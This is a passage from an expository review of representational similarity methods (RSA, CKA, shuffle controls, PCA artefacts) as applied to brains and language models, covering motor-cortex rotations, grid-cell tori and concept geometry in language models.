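An analyst who avoids all these problems can still draw the wrong conclusion from a high score. For example, one system might respond only to how glossy an object is and another only to its shape. A balloon and a light bulb are both glossy and round, and a dog is neither, so the two systems have similar tables of distances for these three objects even though they respond to different properties. *Obstacles to inferring mechanistic similarity using Representational Similarity Analysis* (Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues, 2022) calls this the mimic effect. The score can also fall sharply when the experimenter picks other objects from the same population, which the paper calls the modulation effect.

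Dujmović and colleagues demonstrated both effects with image classifiers. One network learned to sort ordinary photographs into ten categories. Another learned from photographs with one added pixel, whose location indicated the category. The second network relied entirely on the pixel and performed near chance without it. They chose the ten pixel locations so that the distances between them followed the distances between categories in the first network. On photographs with the pixel, the RSA score between the two networks was about as high as between two normally trained ones. Other arrangements of the pixels gave much lower scores.

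A second version of the experiment used recordings from macaque inferotemporal cortex, with a small patch in place of the pixel. A network that used only the patch matched the geometry of the recordings as well as a network trained on natural images did.

The experimenters placed the pixels deliberately, but Dujmović and colleagues argue that similar confounds can arise in natural images because real categories are nested. Cats and dogs resemble each other in shape, colour and texture more than either resembles a ship, so distances based on these properties tend to be correlated. The paper illustrates this with the pictures used to show the match between monkeys and humans. That match is still a finding about geometry, and the failure of simple image models to reproduce it rules out some confounds, but it is weaker evidence that the two species compute the same things from the pictures.

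Cross-validation does not help here, because a confound is as stable from run to run as the property of interest. Analysts can statistically remove only the confounds they have thought of and measured. Dujmovic, Bowers and colleagues (2024), in *Inferring DNN-Brain Alignment Using Representational Similarity Analyses Can Be Problematic*, recommend studies that manipulate the images in theoretically motivated ways. For the glossy objects, this would mean including matt balloons and glossy dogs.

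### Centred kernel alignment

Researchers who compare artificial networks often use centred kernel alignment (CKA) instead of RSA. In its usual linear form, the analyst subtracts each unit's mean activation and computes the dot product between every two rows in each system. This gives two tables, K and L, and the score is

CKA = Σ KᵢⱼLᵢⱼ / √(Σ Kᵢⱼ² × Σ Lᵢⱼ²)

CKA is 1 if the tables are proportional and 0 if they have nothing in common. Rotating the axes of activation space or multiplying all activations by a constant does not change it. Stretching some directions more than others does change it, so directions with high variance affect it most.

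*Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe, 2024) shows that the standard CKA score is unreliable when there are more units than inputs. The score's sums include the diagonal of each similarity table, where an input's row of activations is multiplied by itself. These entries are large and positive even when the two systems are unrelated. According to an approximation that Murphy and colleagues quote, two tables of random numbers, each with N inputs and P units, score about P/(P + N + 1). With 1,024 inputs, that is 0.50 for 1,024 units and 0.80 for 4,096. A debiased version of CKA gives unrelated tables a score near zero.

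The difference between standard and debiased CKA matters for real recordings. Murphy and colleagues compared the layers of two image classifiers with fMRI recordings from people's primary visual cortex and with magnetoencephalography (MEG) recordings, which measure the brain's magnetic fields. Standard CKA rose from layer to layer, even when they shuffled the images so that the brain and network responses no longer matched. For MEG, the shuffled and unshuffled scores were equal. Debiased CKA was zero for the shuffled data and slightly positive for the correctly matched fMRI data, but it showed no alignment for MEG. A researcher using only standard CKA would have found alignment in both the fMRI and MEG data.

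CKA also has a weakness unrelated to sample size. Murphy and colleagues cite work by Davari and others, who found that they could raise or lower CKA at will by shifting a subset of the rows, without changing what the network does.

### When an easy feature hides a hard one

*Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) describes a failure that would occur even with noiseless data, no confounds and a debiased score. In the experiments it reviews, a small network learned to compute two features of a list of binary inputs, an easy one that was a linear function of the inputs and a hard one that was highly nonlinear. The network computed both perfectly on inputs not used in training, and a linear readout from the layer just before the output was enough for each. Yet the easy feature explained over 50% of the variance in that layer and the hard feature only about 5%.

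Most units in the layer responded to the easy feature. Even units that carried information about the hard feature usually varied more with the easy one, so a researcher who labelled each unit by the feature it responded to most would have missed that information. The first few principal components separated the inputs by the easy feature and showed no clear trace of the hard one.

RSA gave misleading results too. Networks that computed both features looked very similar to networks that computed only the easy one, and very different from those that computed only the hard one. In another comparison, networks trained on the same hard features resembled one another less than they resembled networks trained on easy features of the same inputs, even though the networks trained on easy features could not do the hard tasks at all.

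A small example shows how this happens. Four inputs combine two binary features, one easy and one hard. Changing the easy feature moves the activity by a squared distance of 10, and changing the hard one moves it by a squared distance of 1 in a perpendicular direction. The table compares this system with two others that each represent only one of the features.

| The two inputs differ in | Number of pairs | Squared distance, both features | Easy feature only | Hard feature only |
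|---|---|---|---|---|
| The easy feature | 2 | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| The hard feature | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Both features | 2 | 11 | 10 | 1 |

The distances of the system with both features correlate at 0.996 with those of the easy-only system and at −0.42 with those of the hard-only system. The second correlation is negative because, with only four inputs, the easy-only and hard-only distances correlate at −0.5, not because the system does the opposite of the hard task. A system with no trace of the hard feature would therefore have a correlation of −0.5, barely lower than −0.42. If both features had caused equally large distances, both correlations would have been 0.5.

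Other measures give different scores in the same order: 0.87 and 0 with a rank correlation, and 0.995 and 0.10 with CKA. An analyst who already suspects that the hard feature is represented can fit the distances as a weighted sum of the easy-only and hard-only tables, which here gives an exact fit. Otherwise, the analyst sees a correlation of 0.996, with less than 1% of the variance left to explain.

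Lampinen and colleagues attribute the imbalance partly to the order of learning. Networks learn simple features first, and features learned first tend to take up more of the variance. The gap narrowed when they trained a network on the hard feature before the easy one. Features that are common in the training data also tend to take up more of the variance. The researchers also found these biases in transformers and convolutional networks.

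The rest of the explanation is that networks can compute a nonlinear feature in several ways. An example is the XOR rule that rewards red bricks and green apples, from the discussion of mixed selectivity. Each network below has two units, which are either on (1) or off (0).

| Input | Network 1: "red, not apple" and "apple, not red" | Network 2: "red or apple" and "red apple" | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
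| Red apple | 0, 0 | 1, 1 | No |
| Red brick | 1, 0 | 1, 0 | Yes |
| Green apple | 0, 1 | 1, 0 | Yes |
| Green brick | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | No |

Network 1 computes the answer by adding its two units, and network 2 by subtracting the second from the first. Network 1 represents the two unrewarded inputs identically, and network 2 does the same with the two rewarded ones. No transformation can turn either representation into the other, because each lacks a distinction that the other keeps. Four of the six squared distances between inputs are 1 in both networks. The distance between the unrewarded inputs is 0 in network 1 and 2 in network 2, and the distance between the rewarded inputs is 2 in network 1 and 0 in network 2. The two tables of distances therefore correlate at −1, although the networks compute the same function.

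This also affects how neuroscientists judge a model of the brain. They often use the agreement between individuals as a "noise ceiling", the best score that any model could reach. If two brains do the same computation in incompatible ways, the ceiling leaves that computation out, so a model could reach the ceiling while missing something important that both brains do.

The word "bias" is debatable. Lampinen and colleagues acknowledge that the differences in variance are real and have consequences, for example for how far someone has to push the activity to change the output, but they object to using variance as a measure of importance. They also doubt that a new metric will solve the problem. Measures that depend less obviously on variance gave similarly skewed results, and a measure that ignored variance would give as much weight to noise as to signal. In the small network, for example,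 only two dimensions of the last hidden layer could affect the output.

The extreme case is homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer work on data that it cannot read. A toy version adds single digits and keeps only the last digit of each sum. To encrypt 3, the data's owner adds a secret key of 9 and gets 2. To encrypt 4, the owner adds a different key, 5, and gets 9. The computer adds 2 and 9 and returns 1. The owner subtracts both keys from 1, wrapping from 0 back to 9, and gets 7, the sum of 3 and 4. If each key is chosen at random, distances between the encrypted digits reveal nothing about the original digits, but the decrypted sum is always correct. Real schemes can carry out any algebraic computation on encrypted data.

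Homomorphic encryption shows that a system can compute reliably with features that no simple analysis of its activity would find. Lampinen and colleagues do not suggest that brains or language models encrypt anything. Homomorphic encryption is too slow for many practical uses, and they think such constraints may push learned systems towards simpler formats.

### Do models converge on one geometry?

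In 2024, Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which holds that as models become more capable, their representations converge on a shared statistical model of reality. Their main evidence was that better language models had geometries more similar to those of vision models, despite learning from text rather than images. If this is right, findings about one model may well apply to others. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, notes that we might then expect larger language models to share mechanisms too, although the XOR example shows that geometry is not always a reliable guide to mechanism.

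Gröger and colleagues tested the hypothesis again with 12 language models, 17 vision models and 1,024 pictures with matching texts. They identified two reasons why larger models might look more alike even if they aren't. Larger models have more units, which raises standard CKA, as it did in Murphy and colleagues' random tables. They also have more layers, and researchers usually compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the highest score, so deeper models are more likely to get a high score by chance.

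Their correction shuffles the pairing of pictures and texts, using the same shuffle for all layers, and recomputes the highest score each time. The level that only 5% of shuffles exceed becomes the new zero, and a perfect score stays at 1. If the raw score is 0.90 and this level is 0.85, the corrected score is (0.90 − 0.85)/(1 − 0.85), or about 0.33.

Before the correction, a language model's linear CKA with the vision models correlated at 0.86 with its capability. Afterwards, the correlation was 0.45. A second measure, which takes each input's ten nearest neighbours in each model and counts how many are the same, still correlated with capability at about 0.85 after the correction. Chance agreement on this measure is about 1% here, however many units the models have. Gröger and colleagues conclude that models increasingly agree on which inputs are neighbours, but not on how far apart they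 are.

You, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, agree about the distances but argue that the shared structure is not only local. For each model, they found the shortest set of links that joins all 1,024 inputs into one network, called a minimum spanning tree, and counted the links that two models had in common. This overlap also increased with capability, and the trend remained after the correction. They then gave less weight to shared links whose lengths differed between the models. At a setting where a 10% difference in length reduces a link's weight to about 0.39, the score fell to 35% of its original value, and the corresponding score for neighbours fell to 39%. Some fall was inevitable, as they point out, but the trend with capability also flattened as the penalty for differing lengths increased, which is more informative.

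The evidence for global structure is weaker than it looks, because a minimum spanning tree always links each input to its nearest neighbour, and these links make up at least half of the tree. This may be why the tree and neighbour scores had a rank correlation of 0.97 across the 204 pairs of models.

Shuffling can show that the agreement between models is better than chance, but not which shared features produce it. A vision model may place photographs of football matches close together, and a language model may do the same with texts about football, simply because both models separate broad topics. Lampinen and colleagues suggest that systems may converge mainly on the easiest features, which dominate every system's activity whether or not they matter most for its computations. They also offer a more optimistic explanation, that efficient computation and the process of learning leave few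 good ways to represent the world. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) makes a related philosophical criticism of the hypothesis, that without a stronger account of what determines a representation's content, spurious correlation may be mistaken for representation.

Researchers could also compare mechanisms directly. Trott did this with attention heads that attend to the previous token, using nine training runs for each of four sizes of the Pythia language model. These heads appeared at similar points in training, after about 1,000 steps, but their positions in the network were less consistent. This comparison is narrower than RSA, but it identifies what the models have in common.

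### How the prompt changes the geometry

David and Fomin (2026) write in *Context is King* that RSA is still uncommon in work on the internal mechanisms of language models. They used it to test whether the geometry of familiar concepts is fixed. Earlier studies had found, for instance, that representations of the days of the week lie on a circle. David and Fomin told models that the days had only one valid order, a scrambled one that began, for example, with Wednesday and Monday. They then recorded the residual stream at the end of the prompt, averaged it over several phrasings for each day, and compared the distances between days with those expected from the usual order and from the scrambled one.

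In Gemma-31B, the distances correlated at 0.87 with the scrambled order and at −0.03 with the usual one. Of the smaller models, Qwen-9B kept the usual order and Llama-8B did not form the scrambled one. Gemma-31B also still had the usual order when recorded at the token for the day itself.

Several of their controls deal with errors known from brain research. They subtracted the mean first, because uncentred activations distort the cosines between rows just as they do between atoms. Because a distance table for seven items has only 21 entries, they also compared the distances with all 5,040 possible orders of the seven days, and the scrambled order fitted best. They then checked whether the geometry merely reflected each item's place in the list, much as fMRI patterns can reflect the timing of a task. It did not, since the first and last items of a cycle ended up next to each other. Swapping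 one day's activity for another's changed the model's answer accordingly, so the model does use this structure.

This is a strong form of the modulation effect. Two models could have the same geometry under one prompt and different geometries under another, and a single score would not show this. Analysts who claim that models share a geometry for some set of concepts should therefore vary the prompts, token position and layer, and specify which ones they used.

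### Which of these errors occur in language models

| Error known from brain research | Evidence in language models | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Noise inflates distances | Repeated runs add no noise, but an average over a few texts has sampling error | Cross-validate between separate sets of texts |
| The task shapes the table | David and Fomin found that the prompt can replace the usual geometry | Vary the prompt and the order of items |
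| The measure decides the result | Gröger and colleagues found a strong trend with shared neighbours and a weak one with CKA | Report several measures, and say what each ignores |
| Too many units for the number of inputs | Gröger and colleagues found that this inflated claims of convergence | Shuffle the inputs, and use debiased CKA |
| Confounded inputs | The convergence studies' shuffles cannot exclude this | Choose inputs that separate the properties |
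| Strong features hide weak ones | Lampinen and colleagues report this in transformers trained on controlled tasks | Test for each suspected feature separately |

The sampling error in the first row is easy to overlook. An analyst who averages the representation of "Monday" over twenty texts would get a somewhat different average from another twenty. If each concept has its own texts, this variation inflates the distances between concepts, as noisy cells do, and the concepts that vary most across texts will seem the most distinctive.

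Researchers can also test the whole procedure, using a method called model recovery. They generate data from each candidate model, run the usual comparison and check whether it picks the model that produced the data. *Model–Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation* (2025) reports such a test on simulated judgements about triplets of items. The comparison identified the right model less than 80% of the time, even with millions of triplets. For language models, an analyst could train small networks on known combinations of easy and hard features, as Lampinen and colleagues did, and check whether the chosen measure groups the networks by what they compute.

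## Finding low-dimensional structure in brain activity

Neuroscientists also plot the activity of a population of neurons directly and look for a shape, such as a loop that the activity traces while a monkey moves its arm. The loop might reflect how the circuit works, but the task or the analysis can also produce one. Researchers have argued since 2012 about which explanation fits the best-known case, rotations in motor cortex activity. The controls they devised are also useful for checking curves found in other data.

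### From spikes to a trajectory

In a typical experiment, a monkey repeats each kind of reach dozens of times. A single trial is too noisy to plot, because in any 10 milliseconds most neurons fire once or not at all. Analysts therefore align the trials on an event, such as the start of the movement, and average each neuron's firing across them. They then smooth the averages by replacing each value with a weighted average of its neighbours in time. The resulting table has a column for each neuron and a row for each moment of each kind of reach. PCA reduces the columns to a few components. Plotting one component against another and joining the moments in order gives a trajectory. Neuroscientists call the region that these trajectories occupy a neural manifold, even when it is a flat plane.

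Each step can change the apparent structure of the data. Averaging assumes that every trial unfolds at the same pace, and smoothing makes neighbouring rows more alike. Very different data can have the same principal components, as natural photographs and their scrambled versions did. Dyer and Kording illustrate this with a single Gaussian cloud, a set of separate clusters and a line drawing of a dinosaur. Projecting a trajectory onto a plane can also distort it. Kuzmina, Kriukov and Lebedev (2024) compared trajectories before and after PCA in *Neuronal travelling waves explain rotational dynamics in experimental datasets and modelling*, and found that some had reversed their direction of rotation and others had acquired sharp bends.

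### Rotations in the motor cortex

Neuroscientists traditionally described neurons in the motor cortex as tuned to properties of a movement, such as its direction or speed. But a neuron's firing often rises and falls several times during one reach, and its tuning while a monkey prepares to move is almost unrelated to its tuning during the movement. Churchland, Cunningham and colleagues, in *Neural population dynamics during reaching* (2012), proposed that the population instead works as a dynamical system, in which current activity largely determines how the activity changes next.

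They analysed nine data sets from four monkeys, each with 27 to 108 kinds of reach. The averaging and smoothing followed the usual recipe. They also scaled down the strongest responses and, at every moment, subtracted each neuron's average over all the reaches. This subtraction removes whatever the reaches have in common and leaves only the differences between them. They then reduced 200 milliseconds of activity to six principal components and applied a new method, jPCA, which fits the equation

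ẋ = Mx, where Mᵀ = −M

Here x is the population's position in the six-dimensional space and ẋ is its velocity. The condition on M makes it skew-symmetric, meaning that each entry is the negative of its mirror image across the diagonal. With two dimensions, the equation becomes

ẋ₁ = −ωx₂

ẋ₂ = ωx₁

At (1, 0) the velocity is (0, ω), and at (0, 1) it is (−ω, 0). The velocity is always at right angles to the position, because x₁ẋ₁ + x₂ẋ₂ = −ωx₁x₂ + ωx₁x₂ = 0. The point therefore stays at a fixed distance from the origin and circles it at ω radians per second. In six dimensions, a skew-symmetric matrix divides the space into three planes, each with its own speed of rotation. jPCA plots the data in the plane with the fastest rotation.

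The fit returns a skew-symmetric matrix for any data, so Churchland and colleagues also fitted an unrestricted M and compared how well the two predicted the velocity. On the recordings, the skew-symmetric matrix did nearly as well, with 15 free entries instead of 36.

The plotted plane captured 28% of the variance on average, almost as much as the second and third principal components together (29%). Activity rotated in the same direction for every reach, even when two reaches went in opposite directions or curved in opposite ways. The starting point of each rotation depended on the activity while the monkey was preparing to reach. Rotations differed in size between fast and slow reaches, but they weren't faster for fast reaches. In one monkey, the speed was 12.2 radians per second for fast reaches and 13.5 for slow ones, or about 140 and 155 degrees over the 200 milliseconds.

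Neither simulated neurons tuned to velocity nor recordings of muscle activity showed consistent rotations. Churchland and colleagues suggested that the cortex might build muscle commands out of rotations. They reproduced the activity of a shoulder muscle from two rotations (at 2.8 and 0.3 cycles per second in one data set), with correlations of 0.97 to 0.99. This makes the idea plausible, but the test was easy. The model had two amplitudes, two phases and an offset to fit separately for each reach, and five free parameters are a lot for one short, smooth curve.

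### Circles from a firing order

A simpler explanation is that the neurons fire one after another. If one neuron's activity follows a sine wave and another's follows a cosine, plotting the two against each other gives a circle. Lebedev, Ossadtchi and colleagues (2019), in *Analysis of neuronal ensemble activity reveals the pitfalls and shortcomings*, looked for such delays in one of the original data sets, with 218 neurons and 108 kinds of reach. They sorted the neurons by when their average response peaked. Sorting this way produces a diagonal band of peaks even from noise, so the more informative result is that roughly the same order reappeared in individual reaches.

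They then divided the neurons into early, middle and late groups and plotted each group's average activity on its own axis. This produced a bundle of curved trajectories without jPCA. The trajectories hardly changed when they shuffled the reaches separately for each neuron, which mixes up which responses belong to the same reach but keeps each neuron's usual timing.

Next, they simulated 218 neurons with no motor properties. Each neuron produced one bell-shaped burst of activity, slightly later than the previous neuron's, with a random height for each of 108 conditions. jPCA returned circles when the whole sequence began at 50 milliseconds in half of the conditions and at 200 milliseconds in the rest, but not when all the neurons peaked together.

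The two starting times were necessary because of the subtraction step. When the sequence was the same in every condition, subtracting the average over conditions removed most of it, and jPCA returned only noise. Without the subtraction, jPCA found circles in that sequence too. Lebedev and colleagues call the subtraction arbitrary, but Churchland and colleagues defend it as the conservative choice, because a rotation that is identical in every condition gives only one view of the process and could have a trivial cause.

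Lebedev and colleagues also used linear regression to fit the recordings to a circle and a figure of eight, and the weights worked on reaches that had not been used for fitting. This shows how easily a weighted sum of many neurons' activity can be fitted to a chosen curve. It is a weaker objection to jPCA, which can only use patterns in the top six components, whereas a regression may rely on patterns that account for very little of the activity.

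### Waves from smooth data

PCA finds waves in recordings over time, as it does in photographs, even if the activity has no rhythm. Shinn described these "phantom oscillations" in 2023 and, as Dyer and Kording explain, showed that both smoothness and shifts in time can produce them.

Suppose the covariance between two moments depends only on the distance between them. Call it c(0) for a moment with itself, c(1) for neighbouring moments, c(2) for moments two steps apart, and so on. The time course of a principal component is an eigenvector of this covariance matrix, meaning a pattern that the matrix multiplies by a constant without changing its shape. The constant is the variance that the component explains. If we multiply the matrix by a sine wave, sin(θt), the result at moment t is

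c(0) sin(θt) + Σ c(d) [sin(θ(t − d)) + sin(θ(t + d))]

with the sum running over distances d = 1, 2, 3 and so on. Since sin(a − b) + sin(a + b) = 2 sin(a) cos(b), this equals

[c(0) + 2 Σ c(d) cos(θd)] × sin(θt)

The part in square brackets doesn't depend on t, so the matrix returns the same sine wave multiplied by a constant. The same is true of a cosine. If the data are smooth, the constant is largest for slow waves, because c(d) is large at short distances, where the cosine of a slow wave is still close to 1. The ends of the recording complicate this a little, since the first moment has no earlier neighbour, and they determine which frequencies fit. *Physical meaning of principal component analysis for classical lattice systems* (Park, 2024) derives the same link between PCA and Fourier waves for physical systems whose statistics are the same everywhere on a grid.

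Smoothing alone is enough to create such a covariance. Suppose many neurons produce nothing but independent random values, and an analyst replaces each value with the average of itself and the next one. Neighbouring moments now share one of their two original values, so their correlation is 0.5, and moments further apart are still uncorrelated. For five moments, the components are:

| Component | Moment 1 | Moment 2 | Moment 3 | Moment 4 | Moment 5 | Share of variance |
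|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.29 | 0.50 | 0.58 | 0.50 | 0.29 | 37% |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | −0.50 | −0.50 | 30% |
| 3 | 0.58 | 0 | −0.58 | 0 | 0.58 | 20% |

The first component is half a wave, the second is a full wave, and the third is one and a half waves. The first two explain 67% of the variance, and plotting the second against the first arranges the five moments in an arc, even though the original values were pure noise. *From Neurons to Neutrons* (2024) lists two warning signs of this artifact: each component has its own frequency, and lower frequencies explain more variance.

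Shifts in time have a similar effect. If every neuron follows the same signal z(t) but neuron i is shifted by a small time τᵢ, its response is approximately

z(t + τᵢ) ≈ z(t) + τᵢz′(t)

PCA then finds the signal z and something close to its rate of change, z′. If z is a single bump, z′ goes up and then down, so plotting one against the other gives a loop. *Demixed principal component analysis of population activity in higher cortical areas* (2014) warns that this happens when experimenters combine neurons from different sessions, because the timing of responses inevitably varies between sessions.

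Seven of the nine motor cortex data sets combined neurons recorded in different sessions. The other two came from implanted arrays that recorded their neurons simultaneously, and they also showed rotations, so combining sessions cannot be the whole explanation. Real differences in the neurons' delays could still fully explain the rotations. Outside neuroscience, a similar covariance can arise from the statistics of words, for instance if the names of neighboring months appear in similar texts.

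### What each shuffle keeps

A rotation is therefore informative only if it is stronger than expected from simpler properties of the same data. Deciding which of these properties a control should keep is difficult.

Churchland and colleagues compared their recordings with simulated neurons that were tuned to velocity and all responded with the same delay. Michaels, Dann and Scherberger (2016), in *Neural Population Dynamics during Reaching Are Better Explained by a Dynamical System*, simulated 200 such neurons with varying delays (a standard deviation of 72 milliseconds, close to earlier measurements). jPCA then found clear rotations, and the best plane captured 16% of the variance, compared with 14% in a simulated dynamical system. Michaels and colleagues concluded that jPCA alone cannot distinguish velocity tuning with varied delays from a dynamical system.

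They therefore developed a new shuffle. It reassigns each neuron's responses to different reaches, independently of the other neurons, but preserves each neuron's delay and keeps the covariance between neurons at least 95% similar to the original. In the tuned population, the shuffled data rotated about as well as the original (p = 0.71), so the rotations did not depend on which responses occurred together in the same reach. They did depend on this in the simulated dynamical system (p < 0.001) and in the recordings from motor cortex. The result was less clear for a population tuned to position and acceleration as well as velocity (p = 0.09). The shuffle must keep the covariance because an ordinary shuffle destroyed the rotations in both simulations, so it could not be used to distinguish them.

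Lebedev and colleagues also found that the rotations disappeared when they shuffled the recordings and ran jPCA with its usual settings, but they interpret this differently. They think jPCA fails because the shuffle makes the responses so similar across reaches that little remains after the subtraction. This is a good objection to the ordinary shuffle, but it is less convincing against the version that preserves covariance, since the tuned population went through the same procedure and kept its rotations.

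In 2017, Elsayed and Cunningham proposed a more general control, which generates artificial data that share the recording's simple statistics but are otherwise as random as possible. *Network dynamics underlying OFF responses in the auditory cortex* describes three versions. All of them keep the average for each moment, neuron and condition. One also keeps the covariance between moments, another adds the covariance between neurons, and the strictest adds the covariance between conditions. Keeping the covariance between moments makes the artificial data as smooth as the recording, so they contain phantom oscillations too. If a rotation is much stronger in the recording than in the artificial data, it needs an explanation beyond these statistics. According to Kuzmina and colleagues, the motor cortex rotations passed this test.

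| Control | What it keeps | What it destroys | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lebedev and colleagues' shuffle | Each neuron's responses, and so its usual timing | Which responses occurred in the same reach | Trajectories stay curved, but jPCA finds rotations only without the subtraction or with varied starting times |
| Michaels and colleagues' shuffle | The same, plus the covariance between neurons | Which responses occurred in the same reach | Tuned neurons with delays still rotate, but the recordings lose their rotations |
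| Elsayed and Cunningham's artificial data | Averages, and separate covariances for moments, neurons and conditions | Any further coordination, including a consistent firing order | The recordings rotate more strongly |

The last row is easy to misread because a consistent firing order that survives the subtraction can produce stronger rotations than the artificial data, even without a dynamical system. A rotation means that some neurons consistently lead and others follow. The artificial data have no such tendency on average, because the covariance between two neurons is the same whichever comes first. Elsayed and Cunningham's control rules out smoothness and ordinary correlations as explanations, and Michaels and colleagues' shuffle is the better test of a fixed firing order. The recordings passed both, so the rotations are probably more than an artefact of the analysis.

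Small samples weaken both kinds of test. Michaels and colleagues advise caution when there are few neurons or conditions. In *Rotational dynamics in motor cortex are consistent with a feedback controller*, rotations were no longer significant when compared with artificial data if the analysis used fewer neurons. Trying several time windows and smoothing widths also raises the chance of finding a rotation by luck.

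### Waves, feedback and other brain areas

Kuzmina and colleagues revisited the firing-order explanation with 59 recordings from five data sets. They call a firing order a travelling wave, though it doesn't have to move across the surface of the cortex. They show mathematically that such a wave makes the activity rotate within a single condition. Only neurons close together in the firing order have correlated activity, so the covariance between neurons depends mainly on their distance in the order. The principal components of the covariance are therefore wave-shaped, as explained above.

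A wave fitted all the data sets well, including some in which the original researchers had found no rotations, such as recordings during grasping. So a wave alone doesn't make activity rotate together across many conditions. Kuzmina and colleagues found that such shared rotation also depends on how much responses vary between conditions compared with within them. Their conclusion that waves and rotations are typically the same phenomenon is reasonable as a description, but it doesn't settle what causes either. Both a dynamical system and a signal passing through several stages of processing could produce a wave.

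Comparisons between brain areas give the dynamical explanation some support. *Tensor Analysis Reveals Distinct Population Structure* treats each recording as a three-dimensional block of numbers, indexed by neuron, condition and time, and compares two ways of describing it. A few patterns shared across neurons should describe the block better if neurons respond to external variables, whereas a few patterns shared across conditions should do better if the population drives itself. The first description was simpler for all the data sets from V1, and the second for all those from the primary motor cortex. Among existing models of the motor cortex, only the dynamical ones reproduced the structure found there.

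The source of the dynamics is less clear. The feedback study found rotations in both the motor cortex and the somatosensory cortex (which processes touch and the position of the body) when a sudden load pushed a monkey's arm. Similar rotations appeared in simulated networks that controlled an arm, even in networks without internal recurrent connections, where the only loop was the arm's movement returning as sensory input. Churchland and colleagues had argued that feedback cannot explain the first 150 milliseconds or so of a prepared reach, before the hand has moved. Even so, a circuit that generates its own activity can produce the same rotation as one that constantly reacts to the body, so we cannot distinguish them from the plot alone.

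### The grid-cell torus

Low-dimensional activity is expected when an animal does a simple task. Suppose a monkey reaches in eight directions and each neuron's firing varies with the cosine of the angle from its preferred direction. Every response is then a weighted sum of the cosine and sine of the reach direction, plus a constant, so the population's activity varies along only two dimensions, however many neurons the experimenter records. *Neural manifold under plasticity in a goal driven learning behaviour* mentions simple tasks as one possible reason why neuroscientists so often find low-dimensional activity. A manifold is more convincing if it persists when the task changes, or if it predicts something outside the recording used to find it.

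Each grid cell in the entorhinal cortex, for example, fires when a rat is at any of many places that form a hexagonal lattice across the floor. Cells in the same module have lattices with the same spacing and orientation but different offsets. If the rat moves one spacing along a lattice axis, every cell in the module returns to its earlier firing rate, so the population returns to the same state. The possible states therefore correspond to one tile of the lattice with opposite edges joined, which makes a torus, the surface of a doughnut.

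A torus is two-dimensional, but PCA does not show this directly because grid-cell activity extends over six linear dimensions. Each cell's lattice map is roughly the sum of three waves at 60 degrees to one another, and each wave needs a sine and a cosine. Gardner, Hermansen and colleagues (2022), in *Toroidal topology of population activity in grid cells*, recorded many hundreds of grid cells at once and looked for the shape of their activity with persistent homology, a way of counting holes. This method places a ball around each data point and enlarges the balls, tracking which holes appear and how long they last. Brief holes are usually noise, so researchers infer the overall shape from the ones that persist.

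For example, take 12 points evenly spaced on a circle of radius 1, and grow a ball around each. Neighbouring balls touch when their radius reaches 0.26, which closes the ring around a hole. The hole lasts until the radius reaches 1, when the balls cover the centre. A circle has one connected piece and one loop, while a torus has one connected piece, two independent loops and one enclosed cavity. Gardner and colleagues found the torus pattern in the grid cells.

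When a rat explores a room, the hexagonal maps of its grid cells more or less imply that their joint activity lies on a torus. The torus persisted when the rats slept, which is more impressive because they were no longer moving through a room that could produce the shape. Individual cells also kept their positions on the torus between different environments and between waking and sleep, as one would expect if connections between the cells hold their activity on the torus. *Uncovering 2-D toroidal representations in grid cell ensemble activity during 1-D behavior* reports a torus in head-fixed mice running on a wheel. Their task had only one dimension, so it could not have supplied both dimensions of the torus.

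The torus is more sensitive to spike timing than the firing maps are. In *The role of oscillations in grid cells’ toroidal topology*, di Sarra, Jha and Roudi (2025) moved spikes randomly in time. Shifts of about 100 milliseconds made little difference, but shifts between roughly 100 and 500 milliseconds destroyed the torus while leaving the maps largely hexagonal. A rat running at 20 centimetres per second covers only 10 centimetres in half a second, which would only slightly blur a map of widely spaced firing fields. From the recordings and a simple model, di Sarra and colleagues conclude that rhythmic fluctuations in firing are key to making the torus appear. Hexagonal maps therefore do not guarantee that the method will detect a torus. The evidence that connections hold activity on a torus comes more from the recordings during sleep than from the shape itself.

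### Learning within a manifold

Sadtler and colleagues (2014) tested whether a manifold limits what an animal can learn. Two monkeys controlled a cursor through a brain–computer interface, which converted the activity of about 90 units in the motor cortex into cursor movement. *Emerging ideas and tools to study the emergent properties* explains that such experiments are useful because the recorded neurons are the only source of the control signal, and the experimenter knows exactly how their activity moves the cursor. Sadtler and colleagues first found a ten-dimensional linear space that captured most of the neurons' shared activity. They then changed the rule that converted neural activity into cursor movement.

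In the toy table at the start of this account, unit 3 is always half the sum of units 1 and 2. Suppose unit 1 moves the cursor sideways and unit 2 moves it up. If the experimenter swaps the two, the change stays within the manifold, and the monkey can regain control by using familiar patterns for new purposes, such as (0, 2, 1) to move sideways. If sideways movement instead depends on unit 3 minus half the sum of the other two, every familiar pattern gives zero, so the monkey can move the cursor sideways only by breaking the relationship between the units.

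The real changes were less extreme, and the two kinds were about equally disruptive at first. The monkeys quickly learned new rules that stayed within the manifold. *Perturbing low dimensional activity manifolds in spiking neuronal networks* reports that learning was much slower or did not occur when the rules required activity outside the manifold.

This is stronger evidence than a plot of the same ten dimensions, because the experimenter estimated the manifold before choosing the rules, and that estimate predicted which rules the monkeys would find hard. The result concerns learning over a single session, so it does not show that activity outside the manifold is impossible, and it does not identify what imposes the limit. *Manifold-constrained plasticity enables stable learning in recurrent neural circuits* (2026) proposes a model in which recovery from an outside-manifold change requires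 tracking the manifold as it shifts. The model predicts that a brain–computer interface should recover less well if its decoder adapts but its estimate of the manifold stays fixed.

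## Judging circles and curves in language models

Researchers who plot a language model's activations also find circles and curves. These shapes are usually real, because the activations contain no noise and need no smoothing. It is harder to tell whether the model computes anything with a shape or whether the shape only reflects patterns in the training text.

### Circles for days and months

In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) searched for features that need more than one direction. They grouped the atoms of a sparse autoencoder by cosine similarity, rebuilt the activations from one group at a time and applied PCA to the result. In one GPT-2 group, the days of the week lay in order around a circle. Two other groups had similar circles for the months and the years of the twentieth century. Mistral 7B had circles for days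 and months.

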